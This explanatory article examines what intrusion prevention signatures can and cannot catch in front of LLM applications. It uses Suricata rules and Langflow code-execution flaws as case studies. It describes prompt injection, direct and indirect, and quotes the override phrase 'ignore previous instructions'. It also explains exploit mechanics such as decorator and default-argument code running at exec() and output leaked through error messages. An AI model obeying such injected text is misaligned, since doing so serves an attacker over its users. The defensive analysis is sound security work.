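# Network intrusion prevention for LLM systems: what signatures catch and what they miss

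## How an intrusion prevention system reads traffic to an AI system

An intrusion prevention system (IPS) is a device or program that inspects network traffic as it passes through and drops what it identifies as an attack. Most IPSs use signatures, also called rules, each of which describes traffic that identifies an attack somebody has already studied. A signature might specify a web path and a pattern of bytes. Organisations have put IPSs in front of web servers, mail servers and databases for more than twenty years, and now also put them in front of software built on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and generate text in reply.

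An AI server is a program that runs models or builds applications on them, such as Ollama, vLLM, Ray or Langflow. Like other networked software, it has bugs, and an attacker can send a malicious request that exploits one to make the server run the attacker's code. An attacker can also write plain-English instructions for the model to follow. Engineers developed signatures for the first kind of attack long before anyone tried the second, and how much a signature can do against either depends on how the intrusion prevention system works.

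### Detection, prevention and web application firewalls

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. Intrusion prevention does the same and also tries to stop what it finds. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired it, so the 2007 guide was never replaced.

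An intrusion detection system (IDS) only raises alerts, so it can work on a copy of the traffic and run slightly behind. IBM's *What is an intrusion prevention system (IPS)?* explains that the IPS grew out of the IDS. An IPS has to sit inline, where every packet passes through it before reaching its destination. Mistakes are therefore more serious, because a false alarm cuts off a legitimate user instead of just wasting an analyst's time. For this reason, TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* urges particular care with tuning wherever an organisation lets the system block traffic.

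A web application firewall (WAF) does a related job for one or more web applications, usually as a proxy. It terminates the client's connection, reads the full HTTP request, and opens a second connection to the application. This lets it examine form fields, cookies and sessions in detail, but it doesn't interpret other protocols. An IPS covers a whole section of a network and reads dozens of protocols, generally with less detail about any one application. Some products combine features of both, and the difference has little effect on what a pattern can match. The F5 rules for prompts, for instance, raise the same problem as the Juniper ones.

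Signatures are one detection method among several. Some systems learn a baseline of normal traffic and react to departures from it, while others enforce a written policy about who may connect to what. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) reports that operators still rarely trust machine-learning detectors in production, because the decisions are opaque and there are many false alerts, and that rule-based systems remain the dominant choice in many organisations. Cloudflare and Snort, however, have put learned detectors inline. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) reaches much the same conclusion and names Snort and Suricata as the usual signature engines. Martin Roesch wrote Snort in 1998, and Cisco now maintains it. Suricata comes from the non-profit Open Information Security Foundation (OISF). Both are open source and well documented, so they serve as the examples below.

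### One request through the sensor

Suppose a client sends a request over HTTPS to an AI server inside a company. The request is a POST, the HTTP method for submitting data, and its body is JSON, a text format made of named fields. HTTPS encrypts the request with TLS, and the network carries the result as a series of packets.

**Decryption.** The sensor needs decrypted traffic to match patterns, and it usually does not do the decryption itself. A US military security requirement, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2012), requires networks to decrypt all incoming encrypted traffic before it reaches the inspection devices, and does not count decryption as part of the detection system's function. According to its manual, Suricata does not decrypt traffic either. In practice, a load balancer or reverse proxy holds the server's certificate and private key and ends the TLS connection. The sensor then sits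 on the unencrypted link between that proxy and the AI server. Many commercial firewalls decrypt the traffic and then inspect it in the same box.

**Reassembly.** TCP, the transport protocol under HTTP, splits the request into numbered segments, which may arrive out of order. Searching packets individually would miss any pattern split across two of them, so the sensor rebuilds the stream. An IDS can inspect the stream in chunks, but an IPS has to decide on each packet before forwarding it, so Suricata in inline mode inspects a window that slides along the stream as data arrives. The early packets of a malicious request may already have been forwarded by the time the match completes. The IPS then withholds the packet that completes the match, leaving the server with an incomplete request.

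**Decoding and normalization.** Next the sensor recognises the stream as HTTP, splits it into method, path, headers and body, and converts equivalent spellings to one form. For example, a path may contain a doubled slash or an encoded character that the web server would treat as the ordinary one, and a rule written for the plain path should match these versions too. Suricata's *Rules Format* says of the normalized result that "it is not what it used to be; it is an interpretation." That interpretation is only useful if it agrees with the server's. Suricata has profiles that imitate versions of Apache and Microsoft's IIS, plus a few generic ones. AI servers mostly run on newer Python or Go web frameworks, so Suricata applies its best-effort default to their traffic.

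An installation may load tens of thousands of rules, too many to check one at a time against each packet. Suricata first sorts the rules into groups, so TCP packets aren't checked against UDP rules. It then takes one pattern from each rule and searches for all of those patterns in a single pass, using a component called the multi-pattern matcher. It inspects a rule individually only if that rule's pattern was found. Cisco's *Overview* of the same mechanism in Snort shows why the choice of pattern matters, using a rule that contains both "GET" and "/exploit.cgi". Nearly every web request from a client contains "GET", so searching for it would trigger a full evaluation of the rule almost every time. Searching for "/exploit.cgi" rules out most traffic immediately because the string is rare. Snort uses the longest string by default, while Suricata's *Prefiltering Keywords* describes a score based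 on the string's length, its variety of characters and the part of the request where it should occur.

**Full evaluation and verdict.** The engine then checks the remaining conditions of the few rules still in play, which can include the direction of the traffic, the method, further strings and sometimes a regular expression. A rule matches only if all its conditions hold. If several rules match, their actions follow an order of precedence, which in Suricata is pass, drop, reject, alert by default. "Pass" ends the inspection and lets the traffic through. "Drop" discards the packet and alerts the administrator but doesn't notify the client or server, so the client waits until it gives up. "Reject" also discards the packet and alerts the administrator, but it sends an error to the sender. "Alert" lets the packet through and notifies only the administrator. Cisco lists slightly different actions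 for Snort 3, where "drop" discards one packet and "block" discards the packet and the rest of the session.

### Traffic that stays encrypted, and traffic that runs too long

Without decryption, most of this pipeline has nothing to inspect. By default, Suricata keeps following the TLS session and checks it for protocol anomalies, including Heartbleed, a flaw in a TLS library. It stops searching for raw patterns because, according to the Suricata manual, "there is no point in doing pattern matching on traffic known to be encrypted." With the "bypass" setting, Suricata stops following the session after the handshake. The handshake is still visible, as a contributor to the forum thread *Bypassing encrypted traffic does not seem to work* points out.

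Depending on the TLS version, the sensor can record the name of the requested server, the certificate's subject and issuer, and a fingerprint of the client software from the TLS handshake. A rule can use this information to block a known bad destination. But the request's path, headers and body are encrypted, and nearly every rule for protecting an AI server depends on them.

Length is a less obvious problem, because the system may inspect only part of a long stream or request. Reassembly uses a lot of resources, so Suricata by default rebuilds only the first megabyte of a stream. It has a separate limit for HTTP request bodies, which is 100 kilobytes by default. The OISF developers chose this figure over a proposed megabyte after consulting the Emerging Threats rule writers. The 3,072 bytes shown in the manual is only an example. Snort 3 has a comparable setting. A Packt handbook gives its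 default as −1, meaning no limit, and operators can set a limit to improve speed.

Traffic beyond the limit passes through without being checked against the rules for bodies. In *Stream bypass documentation note*, on Suricata's forum, Jeff asked what a sensor loses by skipping a stream that has passed its depth. Part of the reply was that in general nobody wants to look into a huge payload from the middle. That makes sense for a video download, but less so for a prompt, where any sentence may be the one that matters. At the usual rough rate of four characters to a token (the unit in which models process text), 100 kilobytes is about 25,000 tokens, and several current models accept inputs many times longer. Chat applications also tend to resend the whole conversation with each turn, newest message last, so in a long conversation the limit cuts off the newest message. The default does little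 harm for requests that exploit a bug in a server, because they are usually short.

### The parts of a rule

A Suricata rule has an action, a header (protocol, addresses, ports, direction) and a set of options in parentheses. The invented rule below blocks a harmless test string sent to a made-up endpoint. In a rule file, it would be on one line.

```
drop http $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET 8000 (
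  msg:"EXAMPLE test marker sent to demo endpoint";
  flow:established,to_server;
  http.method; content:"POST";
  http.uri; content:"/demo/echo"; startswith; fast_pattern;
  http.request_body; content:"TEST-MARKER-123";
  classtype:policy-violation; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `drop` | The action: discard the packet and raise an alert |
| `http` | Apply the rule only to streams that the engine has recognised as HTTP |
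| `$EXTERNAL_NET any` | Source: any port on any outside address, as the operator has defined "outside" |
| `-> $HOME_NET 8000` | Direction and destination: port 8000 on the protected network |
| `msg` | The text that appears in the alert |
| `flow:established,to_server` | Only complete connections, and only the client's side of them |
| `http.method; content:"POST"` | The method must contain "POST" |
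| `http.uri; content:"/demo/echo"; startswith` | The normalized path must begin with this string |
| `fast_pattern` | Use this string in the fast search, whatever the engine would have picked |
| `http.request_body; content:"TEST-MARKER-123"` | The body must contain this exact string |
| `classtype`, `sid`, `rev` | Category, identifying number and revision of the rule |

Such a rule matches nothing if the operator runs the server on port 9000, if the operator's list of home addresses omits the server, or if the marker sits past the body limit. It also misses an attack from another machine on the protected network, because that traffic does not come from `$EXTERNAL_NET`.

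### Vulnerability signatures, exploit signatures and default actions

If any POST to the made-up endpoint triggered a real flaw, whatever the body, and the first published attack happened to contain the string TEST-MARKER-123, the rule above would be an exploit signature. An exploit signature matches one known attack on a flaw, so here an attacker could evade it by changing the string. Without the condition on the body, the rule would be a vulnerability signature, which matches every request that can trigger the flaw, including ones nobody has written yet.

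Vulnerability signatures are the better kind when they are available, but a request that can trigger a flaw may look just like one from an ordinary customer. If the endpoint has a legitimate use, the broader rule blocks that use too. The rule's author needs a feature that attacks must contain and legitimate traffic does not, perhaps a field that no normal client fills in or a length that no normal value reaches. Some flaws have no such feature, but the Langflow rules have a distinctive path and field to match. Hadi and colleagues note that experts write most rules by hand from vulnerabilities already disclosed, so even the best vulnerability signature can't be written until somebody has described the flaw.

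A rule also has a default action, which is to block, alert, pass, or do nothing because the vendor shipped it disabled. Vendors are cautious with these defaults because they don't know which software a customer runs, every active rule uses processing time, and a false positive from a blocking rule can interrupt a customer's business. A rule that ships as `alert` blocks nothing until an operator changes it, even if it matches an attack exactly. Operators can also stop a whole device from blocking. IBM observes that many products let security teams turn off the prevention functions and use the IPS purely as an IDS.

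### Four places for a sensor

According to IBM, a network IPS usually sits immediately behind the firewall at the edge of the network, with further sensors inside to monitor important assets such as data centres. An application built on an LLM has more connections than a simple website, and they carry quite different text. The application is often an agent, meaning that the model can call tools to query a database, send an email or run a program.

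```
  user or attacker
        |
       (1)  before the application
        v
  application or agent ---(2)---> model
        |    |
        |    +------------(3)---> tools: databases, internal
        |                         services, code runners
       (4)  egress
        v
     internet
```

| Position | What a sensor can read there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the application | Requests from outside: exploits against the AI server, and prompts as users type them | Documents, emails and web pages that the application fetches later and adds to the prompt |
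| 2. Between application and model | The assembled prompt, with the developer's instructions and any fetched text, and the model's reply | Attacks on the application itself; everything, if application and model share one machine |
| 3. Between agent and tools | The actions the model asks for: queries, commands, calls to internal services | The text that led to the action; tools that run as local processes and produce no traffic |
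| 4. Egress (traffic leaving the protected network) | Stolen data on its way out, downloads of further malware, connections to an attacker's server | Attacks that stay inside; content sent over encryption to a permitted service |

Conventional rules work best at position 1 because the company owns the server's certificate, decryption there is routine, and exploits against AI servers arrive by that route. Position 1 is a poor place to catch plain-language attacks when the text enters by another route. Position 2 has the most complete view of what the model reads, but it also has the weakest signal for pattern matching because the attacker's sentence sits among thousands of harmless ones. At position 3, an attack looks more like conventional traffic again because a database query has a grammar, and a policy can forbid a dangerous query regardless of the reason for it.

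Many companies use a hosted model, so their application sends each prompt to the provider over HTTPS, and position 2 lies on the same outbound wire as position 4. Decryption is harder there because the provider holds the private key and will not share it. The company can install an outbound proxy that presents its own certificate in place of the provider's and configure the application to trust it, though some client software rejects substitute certificates. Or it can route all model calls through a gateway on its own network, which inspects the prompt in plain text and then opens its own encrypted connection to the provider. If it does neither, the sensor can see only the provider's name and the size and timing of the exchange, so a rule could block the provider altogether but could not distinguish one prompt from another.

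In the extreme case, a software vendor hosts the assistant's application, the model and the customer's documents in its own cloud. Positions 2 and 3 are then inside that cloud, where the customer's IPS has no access.

### Payloads that run and payloads that persuade

The payload is the part of the traffic that produces the attacker's intended effect when the target processes it. In a classic injection attack, the target is a parser or an interpreter. In SQL injection, the standard example, the attacker types a fragment of database code into the name field of a web form. A poorly written application pastes the fragment into a query, which the database runs.

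Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* traces the weakness to the way developers build LLM applications. The developer writes instructions, called a system prompt, and the application combines them with the user's input into a single text for the model. Both parts are natural language, so the model cannot separate instructions from input by data type. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, brought this to public attention in September 2022, using the example of an application that told the model to translate the user's text into French. When the text told the model to ignore that direction and output a taunt, the model complied.

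That was a direct injection, because the attacker sent the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page, forum post or email, and the person using the application may be the victim. According to IBM, Kai Greshake and five colleagues published the first description of the indirect form in February 2023.

Signatures are much better suited to code payloads than to natural-language ones. A database or a Python interpreter accepts only text that obeys its grammar. To exploit a particular flaw, the attacker must reach a particular path, fill a particular field, and usually call one of a small number of useful functions. The attacker can vary the rest, but these requirements don't change, so a defender can write a rule around them. A natural-language payload has no such fixed parts. The attacker can rephrase the request, change its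 tone, or translate it into another language, and IBM adds that the instruction may even be inside an image. The model may comply with every version, even if no two share a string of any significant length.

Signatures can also block harmless requests. A rule that drops any request containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would block an employee's request to summarise IBM's explainer, which quotes the phrase from a prompt that a Stanford student used to make Microsoft's chatbot reveal its instructions. IBM acknowledges that filters comparing input with known injections miss new ones and sometimes block harmless prompts. The rule would also slow the engine down. It contains only common English words, with no rare string like "/exploit.cgi" for the fast search to look for, so the engine would have to evaluate it in full far more often.

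Patterns can still catch some prompt injection, because attackers reuse prompts that worked, just as they reuse exploit code. But a rule that matches one known sentence is an exploit signature. Nobody has found a corresponding vulnerability signature, because the "flaw" is the model's ability to follow instructions, which the product needs in order to work.

### The arithmetic of coverage

An IPS blocks an attack by signature only if four conditions hold. First, a rule for the attack must exist in time. Second, the rule must be enabled and set to block. Third, the sensor must receive the attack traffic decrypted, on a link it watches, and within the inspection depth. Fourth, the rule must match the attack in the form the attacker used. The limitations that Feng and Sakurai collect from the literature fit these conditions fairly well. Unknown attacks and delayed updates defeat the first condition,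 encrypted payloads defeat the third, and modified variants defeat the fourth.

For an attack drawn at random from those a network faces, the probability of a block is a product:

P(block) = P(rule in time) × P(set to block | rule in time) × P(readable | rule in time and set to block) × P(match | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take some invented numbers. A rule exists in time for 80% of attacks; operators have set half of those rules to block; the sensor can read the traffic in 70% of the cases that remain; and the rule matches in 95% of what is left after that. Then

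0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27

The coverage gap, the share of attacks for which at least one condition fails, is about 73%, even though none of the four numbers looks disastrous by itself. A laboratory test in which engineers load the right rule, switch it on and feed it plain text measures only the last factor, so the result for this network would be 95%.

The product can also be used to compare possible improvements. Perfect matching would raise the result only from 0.27 to 0.28. Setting 90% of the available rules to block, with everything else unchanged, would raise it to about 0.48. This would require no new research, but the operator would have to tolerate some false alarms. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, so even good rules about prompt content don't help when prompts go to a hosted model over a connection that nobody decrypts.

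Each factor has to be measured only among attacks that met the earlier conditions, because the conditions are not independent. Vendors probably write rules soonest for the best-known flaws, and operators probably enable those rules first, so multiplying separate averages could understate the coverage. The result also depends on whether one counts attempts or flaws. A flaw that thousands of scanners try every day is counted thousands of times among attempts but only once among flaws, so the same IPS can look excellent by attempts and poor by flaws.

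## A code injection in Langflow that a signature can match

Langflow is an open-source Python program for building agents and other applications on LLMs. Users connect blocks on a canvas and can edit each block's Python code, which the server then runs. In early 2025 Naveen Sunkavally, a researcher at the security company Horizon3, found that someone without an account could also make a Langflow server run code by sending a single web request. The flaw, whose public identifier is CVE-2025-3248, affects versions before 1.3.0 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

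The attack exploits an ordinary bug in an AI server, without using a prompt or reaching a model. This makes it close to the best case for a signature.

Langflow is designed to run users' code, so Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, doubted several earlier reports of code execution in it. The reported attacks seemed to require that the operator had left the login off or that the attacker already had a password. He looked for an attack that an outsider could carry out with the login on, and found a suspicious endpoint within a few minutes of opening the source code.

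### Why checking code could run it

*Langflow AI Untrusted Control Sphere Remote Code Execution*, which Vaghela wrote for the firewall maker SonicWall, describes the endpoint, `/api/v1/validate/code`, as a helper for Langflow's own interface. While a user edits a block, the interface posts the code to this endpoint, and the server reports syntax errors and missing imports. The request body is JSON, with the Python source in a field named `code`.

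The server first parses the source into a syntax tree without running it, then picks out the import statements and function definitions. For each import, it tries to load the named module. An attacker could exploit this step only by first placing a malicious file on the server, and Sunkavally found no way to do so. The server compiles each function definition and passes the result to `exec()`, the built-in Python function that runs code.

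Running a function's definition doesn't run the code inside the function; it only makes the function available to call later. Sunkavally first tried to get around this by overwriting the names of existing functions, which didn't work, and then turned to decorators. A decorator is an expression written above a function, normally to wrap it in something else such as a login check. Python evaluates this expression when it runs the definition, and it can be almost any expression, including a call that starts another program. The default value of a function's argument works the same way, as another researcher showed soon after the CVE appeared. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* adds that type annotations do too, in some versions of Python.

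The injected code runs at the `exec()` step. Keysight's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) places the execution slightly too early, when Python parses the code, but parsing alone would have been safe. Keysight confirmed on Langflow 1.2.0 that a decorator could create a file on the server without anyone calling the function below it. The server returned an error, but the command had already run.

An attacker can also read a command's output through the error message. Langflow catches errors raised during the check and returns them in the reply, so an expression can run a command and then deliberately raise an error containing its output. Sunkavally used this to retrieve the server's environment variables, which included the username and password of the Langflow superuser.

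Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login. According to Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet*, the server now rejects any request without a valid session token or API key before the endpoint's code starts. The developers left the `exec()` call in place.

### What an attack must contain

To trigger the flaw, a request must be a POST to that path with a `code` field in its JSON body. The field must hold a function definition containing an expression that carries out the attack when Python evaluates it. The attacker can choose the function's name, where the expression appears in the definition, which Python modules it uses and which command it runs. The operator chooses the port. Keysight's test server listened on 7860 and Sunkavally's on 8000, and Resecurity also mentions 8080 and 3000, so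 a rule limited to one port would miss many installations.

The broadest useful rule drops any POST request from a client outside the protected network if its normalized path begins with `/api/v1/validate/code` and its body contains a field named `code`. This is a vulnerability signature, because every attack on the flaw from outside must have these features. The rule also takes little compute to run. The path is 21 characters long and rare in other traffic, so the engine's fast search can use it to rule out nearly everything else. The malicious requests are short enough to fit well within the default inspection limits.

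Unfortunately, legitimate requests look like that too. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025) notes that accepting Python code from users is a core feature of Langflow. With the rule in place, a developer who works from home and connects over the internet would lose the code check every time she edited a block. If all the developers are inside the network, or connect through a VPN that the rule treats as inside, the rule doesn't interrupt their work. Resecurity recommends blocking or rate-limiting the path at the proxy or web application firewall wherever an organisation doesn't need it. An operator can find out whether their organisation needs the path, but a vendor writing one rule for thousands of customers can't.

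A vendor therefore has a reason to add a condition on the code itself. The options run from very loose to very tight:

| Condition on the code | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Matches every attack on the flaw from outside | Blocks honest users who connect from outside |
| A definition with a decorator, or with a call in a default value | Spares most simple functions | Some honest code has these too, and the pattern has to follow Python's grammar |
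| The name of a function that starts other programs | Fewer false alarms | Misses attacks that use a different function, or that only read data already in memory |
| The text of a published exploit | Almost no false alarms | Misses any rewritten version |

The tight signatures would have worked better in practice than their narrowness suggests. Trend Micro lists eight payloads from the attacks it investigated, and one pattern would match them all, because the attackers took the same exploit from a public repository and changed only the command. But a pattern can go out of date almost immediately. A rule that required a decorator, as in Sunkavally's first demonstration, would have missed the default-argument version that appeared within two days of the CVE.

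A rule could also flag requests without credentials, since a legitimate client of a password-protected server would normally send a token or key. But an attacker could evade this rule with a fake token, because the sensor can detect a token but not whether it is valid, and a vulnerable server doesn't check.

### When the sensor and the server disagree

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham made a more general objection to network signatures. A sensor has to predict how the destination will interpret the bytes on the wire, but two programs can interpret the same bytes differently because standards leave some cases open and programmers handle them in different ways. If the sensor keeps data that the server discards, or the reverse, it checks its rules against a request that the server never processed. An attacker who knows of such a difference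 can make the sensor's version look harmless, and a better rule doesn't help because the sensor still applies it to the wrong text.

The standard response is normalization. Unlike the passive monitors of 1998, a device in the path of the traffic can also forward its own clean copy. With a reverse proxy in front of Langflow, the server receives only packets that the proxy built, which removes any difference in how the packets are interpreted. The proxy and the server may still interpret the contents differently, and Suricata has no server profile for FastAPI, the Python web framework that Langflow runs on.

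The objection is stronger against a narrow rule than a broad one. A rule that matches only the path requires the sensor to parse HTTP the same way the server does. If the rule also looks for a suspicious call in the body, the sensor has to decode JSON strings and interpret the resulting Python the same way too. Each condition a vendor adds to avoid blocking legitimate requests is another point where the sensor and the server can interpret a request differently.

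### The rules that vendors shipped

At least three suppliers released network rules for CVE-2025-3248. Fortinet, which builds an IPS into its firewalls, has rule 57790, and FortiGuard Labs, its research arm, records the rule's history in *Langflow.validate_code.Remote.Code.Execution* (2025). Juniper Networks' *HTTP* (2025) lists Juniper's rule, HTTP:CTS:LANGFLOW-MISS-AUTH. The third is rule 2061448 from Emerging Threats, a widely used rule set for Suricata and Snort. kcheung, a Fortinet employee, lists it on Fortinet's forum as a signature that customers of the company's network detection service can use to build their own detections.

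The timeline below combines these entries with Sunkavally's record of the disclosure. It also includes Trend Micro's date for when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Horizon3 reports the flaw to Langflow |
| 5 March | Langflow's developers merge the fix |
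| 31 March | Langflow releases version 1.3.0 |
| 7 April | The CVE appears |
| 9 April | A third party publishes an exploit, and Horizon3 publishes its details |
| 30 April | Fortinet releases its rule with "pass" as the default action |
| 5 May | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| 14 May | Juniper releases its rule |
| 15 May | Fortinet changes the default action from "pass" to "drop" |
| 18 June | Fortinet modifies the rule again |

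Fortinet released a rule to its customers 23 days after the CVE appeared, but for another 15 days the rule was set by default to pass, which can record a match but doesn't stop the traffic. CISA confirmed exploitation during those 15 days. The FortiGuard Labs notice *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*, which Fortinet wrote after CISA's announcement, describes the signature as detecting and blocking attempts, but until 15 May it blocked them only for customers who had changed the default.

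Fortinet doesn't say why it started in pass mode, but the likely reason is caution about false positives. In pass mode, a false match creates a log entry instead of interrupting a user, so customers can report mistakes and the vendor can correct the pattern before anyone depends on it. This makes particular sense for an endpoint that legitimate users call all day. Juniper lists the false positive rate of its own rule as "Unknown". The drawback is that the trial period falls in the weeks just after an exploit becomes public, when attackers are most likely to try it. Fortinet switched to drop ten days later, perhaps because of CISA's listing or because the logs showed no false positives.

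Juniper's entry rates the flaw as critical and gives "drop" as the recommended action, but its "Recommended" field is set to "False". This seems to mean that the rule is outside the set that Juniper advises customers to load. If so, an operator who relied on that set would have had no active rule for the flaw.

Neither Fortinet nor Juniper publishes its pattern, so we can't tell from this whether the rules are broad or narrow. The Fortinet and Emerging Threats rules both have the validation endpoint in their names, and Juniper's description gives the full path, so all three very probably match on it. We can only guess whether they also require suspicious code. Fortinet's rule drops traffic by default, which suggests that it does, since a rule that matched only the path would have blocked some customers' developers. Fortinet labels the June change "Sig Added", which may mean that the first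 pattern had missed a variant.

An operator can test whether the device catches the attack. Keysight sells equipment that replays known attacks, and it has added this one to its library. Replaying the attack through the production device checks more than the pattern, because the test also fails if the rule is off or set to pass, or if the sensor is on an encrypted link.

### Flodrix

When Sunkavally published, a Censys search showed more than 500 Langflow servers exposed to the internet. An early CISA assessment, preserved in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), lists no known exploitation and describes the flaw as not automatable. The updated record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as actively exploited and automatable.

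In one campaign that Trend Micro investigated, the attackers collected the addresses of exposed Langflow servers, probably from a search engine for internet-connected devices, and ran the public exploit against them. Their first commands identified the account that Langflow ran under and read the network settings, the root user's command history, and the environment variables, where operators often keep API keys and cloud credentials. Another command downloaded a short script, which fetched versions of the Flodrix malware for several processor types and tried them until one ran.

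Flodrix adds a server to a botnet that floods other sites with traffic. In the attacks Trend Micro saw, the script started Flodrix with an invalid argument, so Flodrix contacted its controller and then deleted itself. Trend Micro thinks the attackers were finding out which servers could run the malware and which were worth returning to.

A sensor could detect the campaign at several points. The exploit request arrives from outside, the script and the malware come in over connections that the server opens, and Flodrix then contacts its controller. Flodrix's first message is always 255 bytes long and contains fixed values, so it is well suited to signature matching. Trend Micro lists an IPS filter, number 46063, that detects Flodrix while it runs. By the time Flodrix runs, the attackers have already read the environment variables, so a match on outgoing traffic can keep the server out of the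 botnet but can't recover the keys. Flodrix can also reach its controller through the Tor anonymity network, which hides the message from the sensor.

### A later flaw at the same path

A vulnerability signature should match attacks that nobody has written yet. In July 2025, three researchers at Trend provided a test of this when they reported another way to run code through the same Langflow endpoint, on versions that already had the login fix. Langflow had offered no remedy by January 2026, so they published the flaw as CVE-2026-0770 in Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026). The only mitigation they could suggest was to restrict access to the product. A working IPS rule would have been very useful for servers that had to stay reachable.

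To demonstrate the attack, Resecurity uses the same kind of request as the 2025 attack, a POST to `/api/v1/validate/code` whose `code` field defines a function with a malicious expression in a default argument. Resecurity tested the request on a small server that imitates the vulnerable function, and it reports that the same request works on the official Langflow 1.7.3 container.

Vaghela and Resecurity differ over `exec_globals`, the parameter in the advisory's title. Vaghela describes it as an object that the client sends along with the code. In Resecurity's reconstruction, it is a server-side copy of the program's own variables that `exec()` uses as its workspace, and the attack request has no such field. The summary in OSV's *GHSA-g22f-v6f7-2hrh* (2026) fits Resecurity's version better because it attributes the flaw to `exec()` inside the validation function. The method, path and `code`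 field are the same in both versions, so the broad rule from 2025 would match either. If Resecurity is right, even a narrower rule that looked for calls in default arguments should match.

This is an inference from the structure of the request. None of the three suppliers of the 2025 rules documents that its rule stops CVE-2026-0770. SonicWall wrote a separate signature for it (22312), possibly because an older pattern failed, but vendors also like one signature per CVE so that customers can look up coverage by CVE number.

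It is also unclear how an outsider gets past the login that version 1.3.0 introduced. OSV's advisory on another Langflow flaw describes an auto-login setting, on by default, that gives a superuser token to anyone who requests one. That setting could explain the bypass, but Vaghela reports that the attack works even with it off. The broad rule doesn't depend on the answer, because it ignores credentials. A rule that looked for a missing token would miss the attack if the attacker had obtained a real one.

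Resecurity dates the first observed exploitation to 27 June 2026 and counts more than 220 attempts from 64 addresses before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 21 July. Resecurity and Vaghela both say Langflow had a proper fix by then, in version 1.10.1, which compiles submitted functions to check for errors but never runs them. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* reports that no patch existed as of 27 July, but the other two sources describe the changed code in detail, and AhnLab may have been relying on the original advisory.

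A path rule set in May 2025 to drop matching requests would have been in place 13 months before those attempts, but operators may have disabled it by then. They save processing time by disabling rules for flaws they have patched, and anyone who had upgraded to 1.3.0 had good reason to think they no longer needed a rule labelled CVE-2025-3248. The rule was still useful because the first fix changed who could call the endpoint but left the dangerous step in place. It would not have blocked attacks on other endpoints, and GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026) describes CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that reaches `exec()` through a different one.

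## A second Langflow flaw and the delay before signatures

Langflow users can make a workflow public, for example as a demo, chatbot or shared workspace, so that anyone with the link can run it without an account. In March 2026 Langflow's developers disclosed CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in the endpoint that runs public workflows, which lets a stranger run code on the server. Attackers were using it within a day, but the earliest dated vendor rule came after six days. The simplest of the four conditions, that a rule exists in time, was therefore the first to fail.

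### The public build endpoint

Langflow builds a workflow before running it, by reading the workflow's definition and loading each block's Python code with `exec()`. For a public workflow, the definition should come from the server's database, where the owner saved it. But the build endpoint, `/api/v1/build_public_tmp/{flow_id}/flow`, also accepted an optional `data` field. If the caller put a definition in that field, the server built it instead of the saved one. Vaghela, in *Langflow AI Code Injection to RCE Flaw*, adds that the server first checked that the requested workflow was public and then ran the build with the owner's permissions. The caller's definition therefore got the owner's permissions, although the check had covered only the saved workflow.

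According to the advisory, which GCVE reproduces, an attacker needs only the ID of a public workflow and a cookie with any value. An attacker who doesn't know an ID can create a public workflow with the superuser token from Langflow's auto-login setting. Vaghela lists auto-login as a requirement, but the advisory treats it as the easy route. By the advisory's account, a server with auto-login off is still exposed if the link to one of its public workflows has leaked.

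Langflow's developers fixed the 2025 flaw by requiring a login, but they couldn't do that for this one because the endpoint exists for people without accounts. In the patched versions, the server builds only flows stored in its own database.

Rules for the 2025 flaw don't match these requests. Both attacks end at `exec()`, but a network sensor inspects only the request, which goes to a different path. The body does contain a `code` field, nested several levels down in a block's definition, but a rule that also requires the old path won't match. A rule narrowed to suspicious function definitions would also fail because Langflow also runs plain assignments in a block's code while building a workflow, so the attacker no longer needs a decorator or a default argument.

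In March 2026, an operator who searched the Juniper Networks or FortiGuard Labs rule lists for "Langflow" would have found the 2025 rule and might reasonably have assumed it covered the new flaw.

A new rule could match the new path and the `data` field, but legitimate requests may contain that field too. GitHub's *GHSA-V5FF-9Q35-Q26F* (2026), an advisory on a later flaw at the same endpoint, demonstrates the attack by modifying the Python already present in a request from a visitor's browser. If ordinary visitors send Python, the only difference in a malicious request is that its code doesn't match what the owner saved. The server can check for this, but a sensor can't because it has no copy of the saved workflow. A rule writer has to either block visitors to shared workflows or guess which Python is malicious.

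### The first attacks

The best record of the early attacks is Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig, which sells security monitoring for cloud servers, set up honeypots (decoy servers) running vulnerable versions of Langflow at several cloud providers. The advisory was published on 17 March at 20:05 UTC, and the first attempt on a honeypot came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. In the 48 hours after the advisory, Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses.

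In the first of three phases, four IP addresses sent identical code within 35 minutes of one another. The code ran a harmless command that reports which account a program is running under, then sent the result to a public callback service, which testers use to confirm that a target has executed something. The requests carried the name of Nuclei, an open-source scanner that uses a separate template for each flaw. Nuclei's official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written a private one in less than a day.

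In the second phase, attackers used their own scripts to list directories, read the system's list of accounts and try to make the server download and run a program from a machine they had prepared. The third phase, theft, began at 20:55 on 18 March, less than 25 hours after the advisory. An attacker copied the server's environment variables, looked for databases and configuration files, and read the secrets in them.

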